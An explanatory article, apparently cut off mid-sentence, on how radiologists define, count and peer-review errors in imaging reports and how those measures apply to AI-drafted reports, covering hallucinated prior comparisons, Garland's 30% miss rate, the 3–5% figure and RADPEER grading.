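# Overseeing machine-written imaging reports with radiology's error-review practices

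## What is an imaging report, and what counts as an error in one?

An imaging report is the written account of what an X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound examination shows. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, usually writes it for the doctor who asked for the examination. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an estimate of one billion radiological examinations a year worldwide, most of them read by radiologists. AI systems can now produce reports from the images, and some hospitals give them to radiologists as drafts to check, edit and sign. Radiologists have studied the mistakes in their own reports since the 1940s and have settled terms for most of them, but they have none for text that a machine makes up.

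### One chest X-ray, from request to signature

In an invented but ordinary case, a 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever and shortness of breath. The emergency physician orders a chest X-ray and writes her symptoms and "possible pneumonia" on the request form. That note becomes the "indication" in the report. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, point out that the form is often the radiologist's only source of history. In one of their cases, radiologists reading a CT after surgery for oesophageal cancer described the expected postoperative changes but did not mention an abnormal passage between the windpipe and the oesophagus, which nothing on the form had prompted them to look for.

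Who reads a chest X-ray varies between hospitals and over time. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, studied a Seoul emergency department where trainee radiologists read most chest X-rays until February 2024, when a nationwide strike left the work to board-certified radiologists. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a routine in which a junior doctor writes a first version, or preliminary report, and a senior doctor reviews and signs it. The signed report goes straight to the hospital information system, and patients can read it in an app. In the same study, an AI system instead supplied the first version, or draft report, which reached the radiologist's workstation and was copied and pasted into the reporting software, all in about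 three seconds.

The finished report usually opens with short sections giving the indication, the technique (which views the radiographer took) and any earlier examination available for comparison. The findings section then describes what is visible in the heart, the lungs and their lining, and the bones, along with any tubes or lines. The impression comes last and gives the radiologist's conclusion, ideally as an answer to the question on the request form. For this patient, the findings might describe a hazy area at the base of the right lung and a little fluid beside it, and the impression might read "right lower lobe pneumonia". Styles differ a good deal. The Seoul radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, while those from MedGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, had a median of 275 words for the same X-rays.

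The emergency physician then acts on the text by starting antibiotics, ordering a CT or looking for another cause. Brady writes that in the great majority of cases the report is the radiologist's only chance to convey a conclusion to the referring doctor, so a correct observation can still fail the patient if it is worded unclearly. He also insists that a report is an opinion reached by weighing evidence, and that nobody should expect it to be beyond dispute.

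### How a model produces a draft

"AI reporting" covers three jobs: drafting a report from the images, composing an impression from findings that a radiologist has already dictated, and reworking existing text. Park, Oh and colleagues (2024) did the third in *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*, turning 685 spine MRI reports into summaries, patient-friendly versions and recommendations. When the input is text, a reader can check the output against the radiologist's own words, but a draft made from images has to be checked against the images. Here, "draft report" without further qualification means a draft made from images.

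*MAIRA-2* (2024) describes a typical design, from Microsoft Research:

1. An image encoder, a neural network with 87 million adjustable weights, converts the X-ray into lists of numbers that capture its visual patterns.
2. A small adapter network converts those numbers into a form that a language model can take as input alongside words.
3. In training, developers run the system on past examinations paired with the reports that radiologists wrote for them, and adjust the weights so that each next word of the real report becomes more probable.
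4. For a new patient, the prompt can also include a side view, the previous X-ray with its report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections. Every image except the current frontal one is optional.
5. The language model generates the draft one word or word-fragment at a time, each choice depending on the prompt and on the text so far.

Some systems vary this pattern. In AIRead, a commercial model in the Seoul study, the encoder first locates suspicious regions and sorts them into 61 categories of finding. The language model then puts them into words, as Lim and colleagues explain. An older system, CXR-RePaiR, retrieves whole reports or sentences from past reports according to how well they match the image, rather than writing new text.

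The amount of training data has grown quickly. MIMIC-CXR, the public collection behind much of the research, holds 227,835 examinations. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) used 2.4 million from the Mayo Clinic. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report a total of about 6.5 million, covering X-rays of most body regions and mammograms. Their model accepts earlier images and clinical context. No regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

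A model trained on real reports can learn to write comparisons with images it was never given. Radiologists normally have the patient's earlier images at hand, and their reports are full of comparisons. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior" and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. (That slightly overstates the number of comparisons, since "emphysematous change" describes a condition.) A single image can't show whether the heart is "stable", but a model given only that image may still write the word because it follows "heart size is" many thousands of times in the training text. One system in their examples, given no earlier examination, reported that the outlines of the heart and the central chest "are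 stable". *MAIRA-1* (2023) says that models trained to write reports from single images are "forced to hallucinate" the missing context.

A false "stable" in a report can delay treatment, and a false "worsening" can lead to an unnecessary procedure, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. One remedy is to clean the training reports. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) had GPT-4 label each line by how much it depended on an earlier examination, then keep, rewrite or drop it accordingly. Li and colleagues object that a model trained on cleaned reports can no longer describe real change when an earlier image is available. They prefer to adjust the model's internal activity while it generates the text,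 a correction an operator can switch off.

Supplying the earlier image addresses the cause of unsupported comparisons more directly, but it can't help when a patient has no earlier image. MAIRA-2 can take earlier images, yet when Lim and colleagues ran it without any, it still produced comparison statements, in one case for a 29-year-old man with air in the centre of his chest.

### Discrepancy, error and negligence

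Suppose a trainee reads the breathless woman's lungs as clear, but a senior radiologist sees a hazy area at the right base. This is a discrepancy, a difference between readings of the same examination. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) reserve "error" for a reading that is wrong against an appropriate reference standard in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, which draws its concepts from human radiology. If a CT the same day shows pneumonia, the trainee made the error; if it shows clear lungs, the senior radiologist did. Without a CT, a biopsy or other informative follow-up, the question may never be resolved. Agreement between the two readers would not have settled it either, because both can make the same mistake.

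Reference standards also have faults. CT shows some findings that are barely visible on an X-ray, such as emphysema and very small scattered nodules, so Lim and colleagues warn that judging X-ray reports against CT may understate how well the readers did. Brady gives a looser test that many radiologists accept, which counts a report as an error if it departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers. Brady admits that this test remains open to debate in individual cases.

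Much research on AI drafts relies on an even weaker standard, the radiologist's original report. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, present software that compares a draft with such a report and treats any abnormality the report leaves out as absent. In one example, the draft mentioned a catheter running into the stomach but the radiologist's report did not, so the software counted the catheter as unsupported. The patient was on a ventilator, and they concede that a radiologist might judge that the catheter was there all along. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, declined to treat labels from either the original or the generated reports as the truth about the image. A mismatch between a draft and the original report is therefore, strictly, a discrepancy, even when a paper's results list it as an error.

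Negligence is a legal judgement about conduct. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that it depends on whether the physician used the skill and care of a reasonable physician, and that a diligent radiologist can still fail to see an abnormality that looks apparent in retrospect. But an expert witness who knows where the tumour was found tends to believe that anyone would have seen it.

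Errors also differ in clinical significance. An error is clinically significant if it is likely to change the patient's care, but each study sets its own threshold. RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale, marks significance with a letter. Significance can be hard to judge. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports and intended every error to be clinically significant. The radiologists who then read the reports rated only 29% of the errors they logged as likely to change management or follow-up.

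### Failing to see, failing to interpret

Radiologists divide their errors by cause. In a perceptual error, the reader doesn't notice a visible abnormality. In a cognitive error, the reader notices it but draws the wrong conclusion. Brady estimates that 60–80% of errors are perceptual and 20–40% are cognitive. Zhang and colleagues describe a 56-year-old man who was affected by both. He had received radiotherapy for throat cancer, and four successive MRI scans showed an abnormality in his right jaw. The first two reports did not mention it. The third called it a metastasis, but it was bone damage from the radiotherapy, with infection.

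Errors can also be divided by what the report says. An omission leaves out a finding that is present in the images, and a false finding reports one that is absent from them. Other reports mention a real abnormality but give the wrong side, size or diagnosis. This division only partly matches the first, because failure to see a finding normally produces an omission, while faulty interpretation can produce any of these errors.

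The second division is safer to use for machine-written text. A draft that leaves out a pneumonia looks the same whether the encoder detected nothing unusual or the language model defaulted to a common phrase about clear lungs despite the encoder's output.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" is the word people most often use for AI errors, and its meaning is the least settled. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* finds that definitions of it are inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. For imaging reports, most of the confusion comes from two meanings.

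The broad meaning of "hallucination" covers any content that the model's inputs do not support, including every false finding. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a test of general-purpose chatbots, counts fabricated imaging findings in this way. The narrow meaning covers only content that could not come from any reading of the supplied image, correct or mistaken. Lim and colleagues use the narrow meaning. In their study, a model given a single frontal X-ray hallucinates when it refers to a side view, the patient's history, an earlier examination or a measurement. One model's draft, for example, mentioned communication with a physician. If a model reports a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it) that the patient does not have, the study counts this as a false positive and scores it separately.

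Suppose a model drafts a report from only the breathless woman's frontal X-ray. A CT and an expert panel have established that she has a mildly enlarged heart, a small effusion (fluid around the right lung), and pneumonia in the right lower lobe. The draft, invented for this example, has five sentences.

| Sentence in the draft | Reference standard | Broad meaning | Narrow meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
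| The heart is mildly enlarged. | Correct | No | No |
| There is a small right pleural effusion, unchanged from the prior radiograph. | Effusion real; model had no prior | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| There is a small left pneumothorax. | No pneumothorax | Hallucination | No |
| There is a nodule in the left upper lobe. | No nodule | Hallucination | No |
| No displaced rib fracture. | Correct | No | No |

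Three of the draft's five sentences are hallucinations in the broad sense, a rate of 60%, and one is a hallucination in the narrow sense, a rate of 20%. Removing "unchanged from the prior radiograph" lowers the narrow rate to zero, but the draft still reports a pneumothorax that could lead someone to put a drain into a healthy chest. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. Lim and colleagues count reports that contain at least one hallucination, and by that measure the original draft scores 100% under either definition. Published rates range from below 1% to above 70% and are hard to interpret without knowing which definition and unit were used.

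The draft's worst fault is that it never mentions the pneumonia, the one thing the emergency physician asked about. The table does not include this fault. A few authors do count omissions as hallucinations. *ReXTrust* (2024) includes critical omissions, and Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, list missed findings. Most authors don't count omissions, so a model can get a low hallucination rate by including very little in its reports.

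## How often are radiologists' reports wrong?

Published error rates for radiologists range from under 1% to 90%. Most of this spread comes from which examinations the researchers counted and what the person judging each report already knew, though radiologists also differ in skill. The two most quoted figures, 30% and 3–5%, can both be true of the same radiologist.

### Garland and the tuberculosis surveys

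In the 1940s, American health services screened large groups of people for tuberculosis with chest X-rays, usually on small film. A board of two radiologists and three chest specialists, formed in 1944, tested how well small film performed. All of the roughly 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution had chest X-rays by four methods, and the five experts read every set of films independently. Yerushalmy (1947) analysed the results in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*.

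On full-size film, the usual standard, one expert picked out 50 of the 1,256 films as suggesting tuberculosis and another picked out 100. A colleague whom Yerushalmy calls reader N picked out 59, then failed to diagnose tuberculosis on 24–30% of the same people's films made by the other methods. Two to three months later, the experts read the full-size films again. On the first reading, N had missed 22% of the films that he called positive on the second. Since he was reading identical films, the inconsistency came from his reading, and his misses on the other films may not have been due to the methods used to make them.

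Yerushalmy then looked at majority opinion. At least three of the five experts had called 61 of the full-size films positive. When Yerushalmy counted a miss only if at least three experts made it, each of the other methods missed just 10% of the 61. But nobody knew which of these people had tuberculosis, and the only way to find out within the study was to trust one of the methods being tested. Yerushalmy had therefore counted discrepancies, an unknown number of which were errors.

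L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, brought this work to the profession's attention. Garland (1949), in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures*, presented it alongside similar results from other branches of medicine, including a 28% error rate in chemical analyses at 59 hospital laboratories. The best-known figures come from Garland (1959), in *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures*. Experienced radiologists missed disease in 30% of the chest films that showed it, saw disease in 2% of those that did not, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. One professor of radiology hoped that Garland would drop the subject because the results were "so morale-disturbing". Other radiologists assured him that they would do better in their everyday work.

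Later accounts have muddled these numbers. In *Let us talk about mistakes*, Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024) describe a single study of 5,000 chest X-rays, published in 1959, with discrepancy rates of 30% between readers and 21% between repeat readings by the same reader. They call Garland's 1959 work the first evaluation of error in radiology, though the 1949 paper appeared ten years earlier. They also misreport a miss rate as a disagreement rate.

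The 30% miss rate is also for faint tuberculous shadows, and radiologists would not miss collapsed lungs that often. In a note printed just before Yerushalmy's paper, Francis Weber, who headed the Tuberculosis Control Division, stressed that the abnormalities in these surveys were subtle and very small, and that X-rays show almost all gross disease.

### How 30% becomes 3.6%

Garland explained in 1959 why one reader can have two error rates. Suppose a reader looks at 100 films, of which 10 show disease and 90 do not, then misses three of the diseased ones and sees disease in two of the normal ones. Five films in 100 are wrong, which is 5%. But the point of the exercise was to find the ten patients with disease, and the reader missed three of them, which is 30%. (Garland also offered a combined figure of about 32%. It adds a percentage of the positive films to a percentage of the negative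 ones, so it isn't a share of any group of films.)

The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of examinations that are abnormal, *m* the share of abnormal examinations that the radiologist misreads, and *f* the share of normal examinations in which the radiologist reports something that isn't there. Then:

share of all reports that are wrong = (*p* × *m*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*)

If *m* is 30% and 12% of examinations are abnormal (an assumed figure), the radiologist misreads 36 of the 120 abnormal examinations in every 1,000. Ignoring false positives, 3.6% of all reports are then wrong. If the radiologist also over-reads 2% of the 880 normal examinations, as Garland's readers did, about 18 more reports are wrong and the total rises to 5.4%.

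The result depends heavily on *p*, as the next table shows. The last column gives the error rate of someone who signs every examination as normal without looking at it.

| Share abnormal (assumed) | Wrong reports, misses only | Wrong reports, with 2% over-reading | Everything called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 12% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 12% |
| 50% | 15% | 16% | 50% |

The 5% row is close to the share of positive films in the Veterans' Administration survey, where the majority of experts called 61 of 1,256 films positive. In such a population, a person who reported every film as normal without looking at it would have an error rate of about 5%, which is within the range usually quoted for practising radiologists. An error rate across all reports means little without the share of examinations that were abnormal.

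The calculation shows that the 30% and 3–5% figures are compatible, but it doesn't confirm either. A different assumption about *p* would have given a worse fit.

### Where the 3–5% comes from

Brady takes the figure from *Accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (2007) by Leonard Berlin, an Illinois radiologist who has written for decades on missed diagnoses and malpractice. The figure is based on a small group of quality-review projects. Siegle and colleagues at the University of Texas reviewed readings from six community hospitals in 1998 and found a mean rate of 4.4%. *RADPEER quality assurance program* (Borgstede, Lewis and colleagues, 2004) covered more than 250 radiologists and 20,000 examinations during a trial of the peer-review scheme and found a rate of 3–3.5%. A third project, with 26 radiologists and 6,703 cases, found a rate of 3.48%.

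All three studies used ordinary workloads, including normal examinations, as the denominator and judged each report against a colleague's opinion. Siegle and Borgstede both used the word "disagreement" in their titles, and that is what they measured. Later writers repeated the number as an "error rate". It also depends on how readily radiologists fault each other's work, a known weakness of peer review.

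Brady reports that an error rate of 4% across the world's billion examinations a year would mean about 40 million errors. That is a fair indication of scale, but it extrapolates from the disagreements of a few hundred radiologists to every country and type of scan.

Brady also lists a 1999 study of everyday work in which two observers read emergency-department X-rays and had a major disagreement in 5–9% of cases. The estimated error rate for each observer was lower, at 3–6%, because a disagreement can come from either observer's mistake. If two observers seldom make the same mistake, their disagreement rate will be roughly the sum of their error rates.

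### Reading again, with and without the first report

CT has the largest body of evidence. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Wu and colleagues searched the literature from 1946 to June 2012 and pooled 58 studies with 388,123 CT examinations of adults. Each study used a second radiologist's reading as the reference. The overall discrepancy rate was 7.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6–10.3%), and the major discrepancy rate was 2.4% (1.7–3.2%). The major discrepancy rate was about the same for first readings by trainees and by qualified staff.

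The most important result in the meta-analysis is that second radiologists had a higher rate of major discrepancies when they could not see the first report. The rate was 2.0% in the 43 studies where they could see it and 12.1% in the five where they could not. The second figure is based on few studies and has a very wide confidence interval, from 4.4% to 29.4%. Those five studies may also have differed in other ways, such as having harder cases. Still, the higher rate is what one would expect if seeing a written report draws the next reader towards agreement.

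Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital (2010) had three experienced specialists in abdominal imaging re-read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a pool of 90 that the three had originally reported. Each re-read 30 of their own cases and 30 of their colleagues' without seeing the earlier reports. According to Brady, they had a major discrepancy with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. With roughly 90 comparisons of each kind, the six-point gap could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that radiologists agree with themselves less than with others. But lack of expertise can't explain most of the disagreement, because the 32% comes from the same specialist reading the same scan twice.

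These results resemble Garland's 30% only by coincidence, although some writers treat them as a repeat of it. Garland measured the share of diseased films that readers missed, while Abujudeh counted major discrepancies, which need not be errors.

For abdominal CT, Wu and colleagues found a pooled major discrepancy rate of 2.6%, a tenth of what Abujudeh found among specialists. Blinding probably accounts for much of the gap, though research groups also differ in what they count as major. Neither method gives the true error rate, because reviewers who can see the first report let some mistakes pass, while blinded reviewers introduce some differences they would have accepted as reasonable had they seen it. The true rate of major errors in ordinary CT reports probably lies between 2% and the blinded figures, and these studies can't narrow that range without biopsies or follow-up.

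The discrepancy rate also depends on the second reader's expertise. Brady cites a 2007 study in which specialist neuroradiologists re-read brain and spine scans first reported by general radiologists, and recorded major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. In cancer patients' CTs, a 2008 study found discordant readings in 31–37% of cases, which altered the stage of the cancer in 19% and treatment in up to 23%. Radiologists can easily disagree when measuring tumours and judging whether they have grown.

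### Cancers visible in retrospect

Another way to find errors is to review the earlier images of patients who turn out to have cancer. Brady lists several such studies. Muhm and colleagues (1983) looked at lung cancers found by X-ray screening and could see 90% of them on earlier X-rays, in one case 53 months earlier. Forrest and colleagues (1981) found a false-negative rate of 40% in the earlier chest X-rays of people later diagnosed with lung cancer. Quekel and colleagues (1999) found a miss rate of 19%. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 millimetres, and the median delay was 472 days.

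During these delays, 43% of the tumours progressed from stage T1 to the larger T2, according to Relias Media's *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, a summary of Quekel's study. In most of the missed cases, overlapping structures such as ribs and blood vessels helped hide the cancer. The summary also puts earlier estimates of missed lung cancer at 25–90% and attributes the spread to differences in design and in what each study was meant to count.

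Part of the spread comes from hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe wrongly that they would have predicted it. Harvey and colleagues (1993) measured this effect by having radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had later shown up on a mammogram before anyone could feel it. Radiologists found signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier mammograms when they did not know the outcome, and in 75% when they did. The images were the same, so much of what is called "visible in retrospect" can be seen only by someone who has been told where to look.

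Even 41% overstates how often the original radiologists made an avoidable error. A radiologist who flags every faint density will find more early cancers but also recall many healthy women. Retrospective studies of cancer patients include no healthy women, so they can't measure these unnecessary recalls.

*Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* (Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2022) covers every report from a 34-month period at a large hospital in Fukuoka, Japan. The researchers searched the 135,251 reports for phrases such as "looking back", "re-reading" and "addendum", and kept only findings that an earlier report had left out. They found 962, or 0.71 for every 100 examinations. The rate was 0.87% for CT and 0.57% for MRI. Small abnormalities in the lung on CT made up 22% of the total. Elsewhere, a similar search of abdominal and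 pelvic CT reports for the word "addendum" found errors in about 0.5% of the reports.

These figures are minimums because the search finds a miss only if someone later notices it and writes it down. It usually won't find misses in patients who never have another scan. Noguchi and colleagues add that radiologists don't always mention earlier misses and that physicians are often reluctant to record a colleague's mistake. They also excluded misinterpretations and counted only omissions.

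### Case mix, modality and workload

Case mix includes the number of abnormalities per patient as well as the share of examinations that are abnormal. Patients with several abnormalities are harder to report completely, because radiologists tend to stop searching after they find one. In one experiment, radiologists reported 75% of the abnormalities in examinations with one or two, but only 41% in examinations with three or more. A hospital that treats very sick patients will therefore produce more incomplete reports than an outpatient clinic with the same staff.

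Error rates also vary with modality and body region. In Wu's meta-analysis, major discrepancy rates were 0.8% for CT of the head and 0.7% for the spine, compared with 2.8% for the chest and 2.6% for the abdomen. Brady cites a review in which clinically significant error rates ranged from 2% to 20%, depending on the type of examination. Of the 1,269 known errors that Kim and Mansfield classified from a US Army medical centre, 54% were on plain X-rays, but this share can't show how often X-ray reports are wrong without the number of X-rays read.

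Knowing the patient's history improved radiologists' accuracy only slightly in a 1997 experiment that Brady includes. Five experienced radiologists read the same mix of normal and abnormal X-rays twice, five months apart, first without the history and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Both error rates were therefore at least 20%, far above 3–5%, on cases that the researchers had chosen and whose answers they had confirmed.

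Burti and colleagues cite several studies in which radiologists detected fewer abnormalities after long reading sessions and when they had many examinations to report. Working arrangements may also contribute to errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Audit finds high discrepancy rate in teleradiologists' reports* covers a UK audit of emergency abdominal CT in which some readers worked offsite and had no affiliation with the hospital that performed the scan. A department's yearly average hides such differences between shifts and readers.

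Burti and colleagues also point out that discrepancy rates have stayed fairly stable for decades, even though imaging technology has improved enormously. This may be partly because newer scans give radiologists far more to miss. A chest CT, for example, shows far smaller abnormalities than a 1940s film did.

### Which figures suit a comparison with AI

Comparing an AI system's error rate with a radiologist's is fair only if researchers measured both in the same way. The table lists what each method would require.

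| Method | Denominator | Judged against | Radiologists' rate | Fair comparison for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey films (Garland) | Chest films showing disease | Expert readings | 30% missed | Its miss rate on equally faint disease |
| Routine review (Siegle; Borgstede and colleagues) | All examinations reviewed | A colleague's opinion | 3–4.4% | Its reports in routine work, under the same review |
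| Second reading, first report visible (Wu) | All CTs in 43 studies | Second radiologist | 2.0% major | Its drafts, judged by a radiologist who can see them |
| Second reading, first report hidden (Wu) | All CTs in 5 studies | Second radiologist | 12.1% major | Its drafts, set against an independent reading |
| Blind re-reading by specialists (Abujudeh) | Abdominal and pelvic CTs | Colleague's or own earlier report | 26% and 32% major | Its drafts on similar scans, set against a specialist's report |
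| Looking back from a known cancer (Muhm, Forrest, Quekel, Harvey) | Patients with cancer | Later diagnosis | 19–90% | Its readings of the same earlier images, with false alarms counted |
| Misses noted in later reports (Noguchi and colleagues) | All examinations | A later report | 0.71% | None, because most misses go unrecorded |

The blinded figures are the closest comparison for most published tests of AI drafts, because those tests compare the draft with a report that a radiologist wrote independently. If AI drafts have major differences from the original reports in 12% of CTs, they are doing about as well as the second radiologists in Wu's five blinded studies, provided that the cases and the definition of "major" are similar. A count of all differences is comparable only to a figure for radiologists that also includes minor discrepancies.

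The 3–5% error rate that people cite most often is usually the wrong benchmark for a machine system, because developers tend to test their systems on collections with many abnormal examinations. If half the examinations in a test are abnormal, a radiologist who misses 30% of abnormalities will get at least 15% of the reports wrong. A system with an error rate of 10% on that test is doing better than the radiologist, even though its rate is two or three times the 3–5% figure. The safest comparison is to have radiologists and the system report the same examinations, and to check both against a reference standard that neither supplied.

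## How does peer review grade errors, and which does it miss?

The best test of a report is what later happens to the patient. Radiology departments seldom use this test because the true diagnosis can take a long time to emerge and following up every patient would need too many staff (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*). Instead, radiologists grade each other's reports. The most common scheme in North America is RADPEER, in which reviewers usually agree with more than 95% of the reports they grade. Radiologists who read the same images without seeing the first report disagree with it much more often.

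### A RADPEER review, step by step

By 2013, more than 10,000 radiologists, about a third of those in the United States, had taken part in RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review program. A review begins during ordinary work, when a radiologist opens a new examination and finds an earlier one of the same part of the body. Suppose a man with a lung mass has a chest CT in March and another in September. The March report describes the mass but does not mention a 1.5-centimetre lump in an adrenal gland, where lung cancer often spreads. By September the lump has doubled in size. The College's *RADPEER* web page and two of its manuals, *RADPEER User Instructions* and the *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, describe the review procedure from this point.

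1. The radiologist compares the September images with the March images and report, as she would when reading any follow-up scan.
2. She notices that the lump was already visible in March. The College doesn't ask her for a separate reading of the old scan, because the opinion she has just formed is enough.
3. She gives the March report a number for how readily a radiologist should have made the finding, and a letter for whether the error was likely to matter clinically.
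4. For a grade of 2b or worse, she can record a reason (interpretation, perception or communication). She can also add a comment of up to 400 characters.
5. The software holds every grade of 2b or worse until the department's chair or quality committee has looked at the case. The committee can change the grade. The department then sends the record to the College, which compiles statistics for each radiologist and each practice.

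The College's guide lists a nearly identical case under grade 3b. The other examples in the table also come from the guide, except the invented one for grade 1.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | Both radiologists consider a chest X-ray normal |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be clinically significant | A 5 mm pneumothorax on a poor portable X-ray, taken after placement of a line in a chest vein |
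| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be clinically significant | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; unlikely to be clinically significant | A 5 mm kidney stone that is not blocking the flow of urine |
| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; likely to be clinically significant | A skin fold in a newborn, read as a pneumothorax, after which the baby received a chest tube |

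The number in the grade depends on how hard the abnormality is to see. Missing a small subdural haematoma (bleeding under the brain's outer lining) on an ordinary brain CT is a 3b, but missing one around the tentorium, a fold of that lining near the back of the head, is a 2b.

The scale had four grades until 2016, when a revision reduced it to three. In the old version, grade 3 covered diagnoses that a radiologist should usually make, and grade 4 covered those a radiologist should almost always make. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* uses the revised version, but many published rates come from the old one.

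A "clinically significant" error rate from before 2016 is not a 3b rate, because researchers often gave that label to all grade 3 and 4 errors, although those grades described how obvious the error was. O'Keeffe and colleagues did so for ten errors, including an old spinal fracture, an unchanged calcified spot in a shoulder blade, and a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at one end) missed on a bone scan. On the current scale, a reviewer could reasonably grade several of these 3a.

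### What the databases show, and what blinded readers find

O'Keeffe and colleagues tested a version of RADPEER at a large outpatient practice in Edmonton, Canada. Software randomly picked earlier examinations relevant to the day's work, and ten radiologists graded 1,705 reports. They agreed with 99.1% of the reports and disagreed with 12 (0.7%), giving 10 of those 12 (0.6% of all reports) a grade of 3 or 4.

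Six earlier studies that O’Keeffe and colleagues list for comparison had disagreement rates of 2.9–4.4%. In the four that broke the figures down, grades 3 and 4 made up 0.2–3.0% of all reviews. (The list puts Borgstede's trial of RADPEER at 3.7%, slightly above the 3–3.5% that others usually quote.)

In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) studied eight specialist neuroradiologists at a Montreal hospital. Peer-review studies had reported error rates of 3–6%, so the researchers predicted about 5%. Unlike those studies, theirs put 119 head CTs back into the next day's work as if they were new, and the second radiologist could not see the first report. The radiologists knew about the study but could not tell which scans belonged to it.

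In 15.1% of cases, one radiologist's report included a clinically relevant finding that the other's left out, or the two reports contradicted each other on whether a disease had progressed or returned. In one pair, a radiologist saw signs that a brain metastasis had come back and a colleague did not mention them. In another 9.2%, both reports described the same finding but gave different locations or severities. The radiologists agreed well on whether a scan was abnormal, but much less on what the abnormality was.

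The next table sets the Edmonton and Montreal results beside two studies whose designs fall between them.

| Study | Reports | What the second reader could see | Any disagreement | Clinically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Keeffe and colleagues | 1,705 outpatient examinations, no CT or MRI | The first report and a newer examination | 0.7% | 0.6% (old grades 3 and 4) |
| *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* | 1,250 CTs first reported by trainees | The trainee's report | 14% | 6% (grades 2b and 3b) |
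| Morozov, Guseva and colleagues (2018), in *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* | 23,199 CT and MRI examinations in Moscow | The examination and report, without the patient's details | 25% | 6% |
| Guérin and colleagues | 119 head CTs | Nothing from the first reading | 24% | Not graded; most had little effect on care |

These studies differ in their cases and definitions, so the percentages can't measure the effect of any one feature. The trainee study is informative, though, because it used RADPEER grades and still found a 3b rate of 3%. Its senior doctors had to issue the final report themselves, so they had a strong reason to correct the first version. Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Wu's meta-analysis found similar rates for trainees and qualified staff.

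### Why reviewers find so little

Radiologists don't like to mark each other down. In Orenstein's *Peerless Review*, Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of radiology quality at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, says that 99% of the RADPEER grades there were 1s, which she did not believe. The department wasn't using the grades for anything, yet radiologists who received anything other than a 1 worried about who would see it. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers gave a grade of 1 and then criticised the report in the comments. They also cite an institution where individual radiologists' rates for grade 2 ranged from zero to 7.3%. Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain all of that range.

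Reviewers also grade with hindsight. This helps them find errors, as the September CT did with the adrenal lump, but it can distort their judgement of whether a miss was understandable. In the pancreatic cancer study, the reviewer already knew where the tumour had eventually appeared when deciding whether the first radiologist should have seen it.

Guérin and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who reads the first report may be satisfied too soon, stop searching and miss errors. Their second readers had neither the first report nor a later scan, yet they disagreed with the first reader more often than peer reviewers do. The first report's influence and reviewers' leniency together therefore probably outweigh the advantage of seeing a later scan.

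Reviewers can also avoid difficult cases. At Lahey, they could skip a case by closing it, and Broder says many did so when the case was hard or contained a mistake. In Edmonton, radiologists never completed 24% of the reviews the software assigned them, and one completed only 75 of 288. O'Keeffe and colleagues think that under RADPEER the most complex cases are the most likely to go unreviewed.

Reviewers in Edmonton gave a grade of 3 or 4 to 10 of 1,705 reports, or 0.6%. If the rate were ten times as high among the roughly 535 skipped cases, they would add about 31 more, raising the overall rate to 1.8%. That is still far below the 12.1% of major discrepancies in Wu's blinded CT studies. Like Noguchi's search of later reports, RADPEER leaves out patients who never have another scan.

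Large numbers of normal examinations lower the disagreement rate further. Edmonton's reviewers graded 385 mammography reports and disagreed with none. Most mammograms are screening examinations with no significant abnormality, so there was little to miss. Excluding the mammography reports would have raised the practice's disagreement rate from 0.7% to 0.9%, so case mix explains only a small part of the low rate there.

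### Would two graders give the same grade?

A rate of 3b errors is useful only if radiologists agree on what a 3b is. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that graders would reach by luck:

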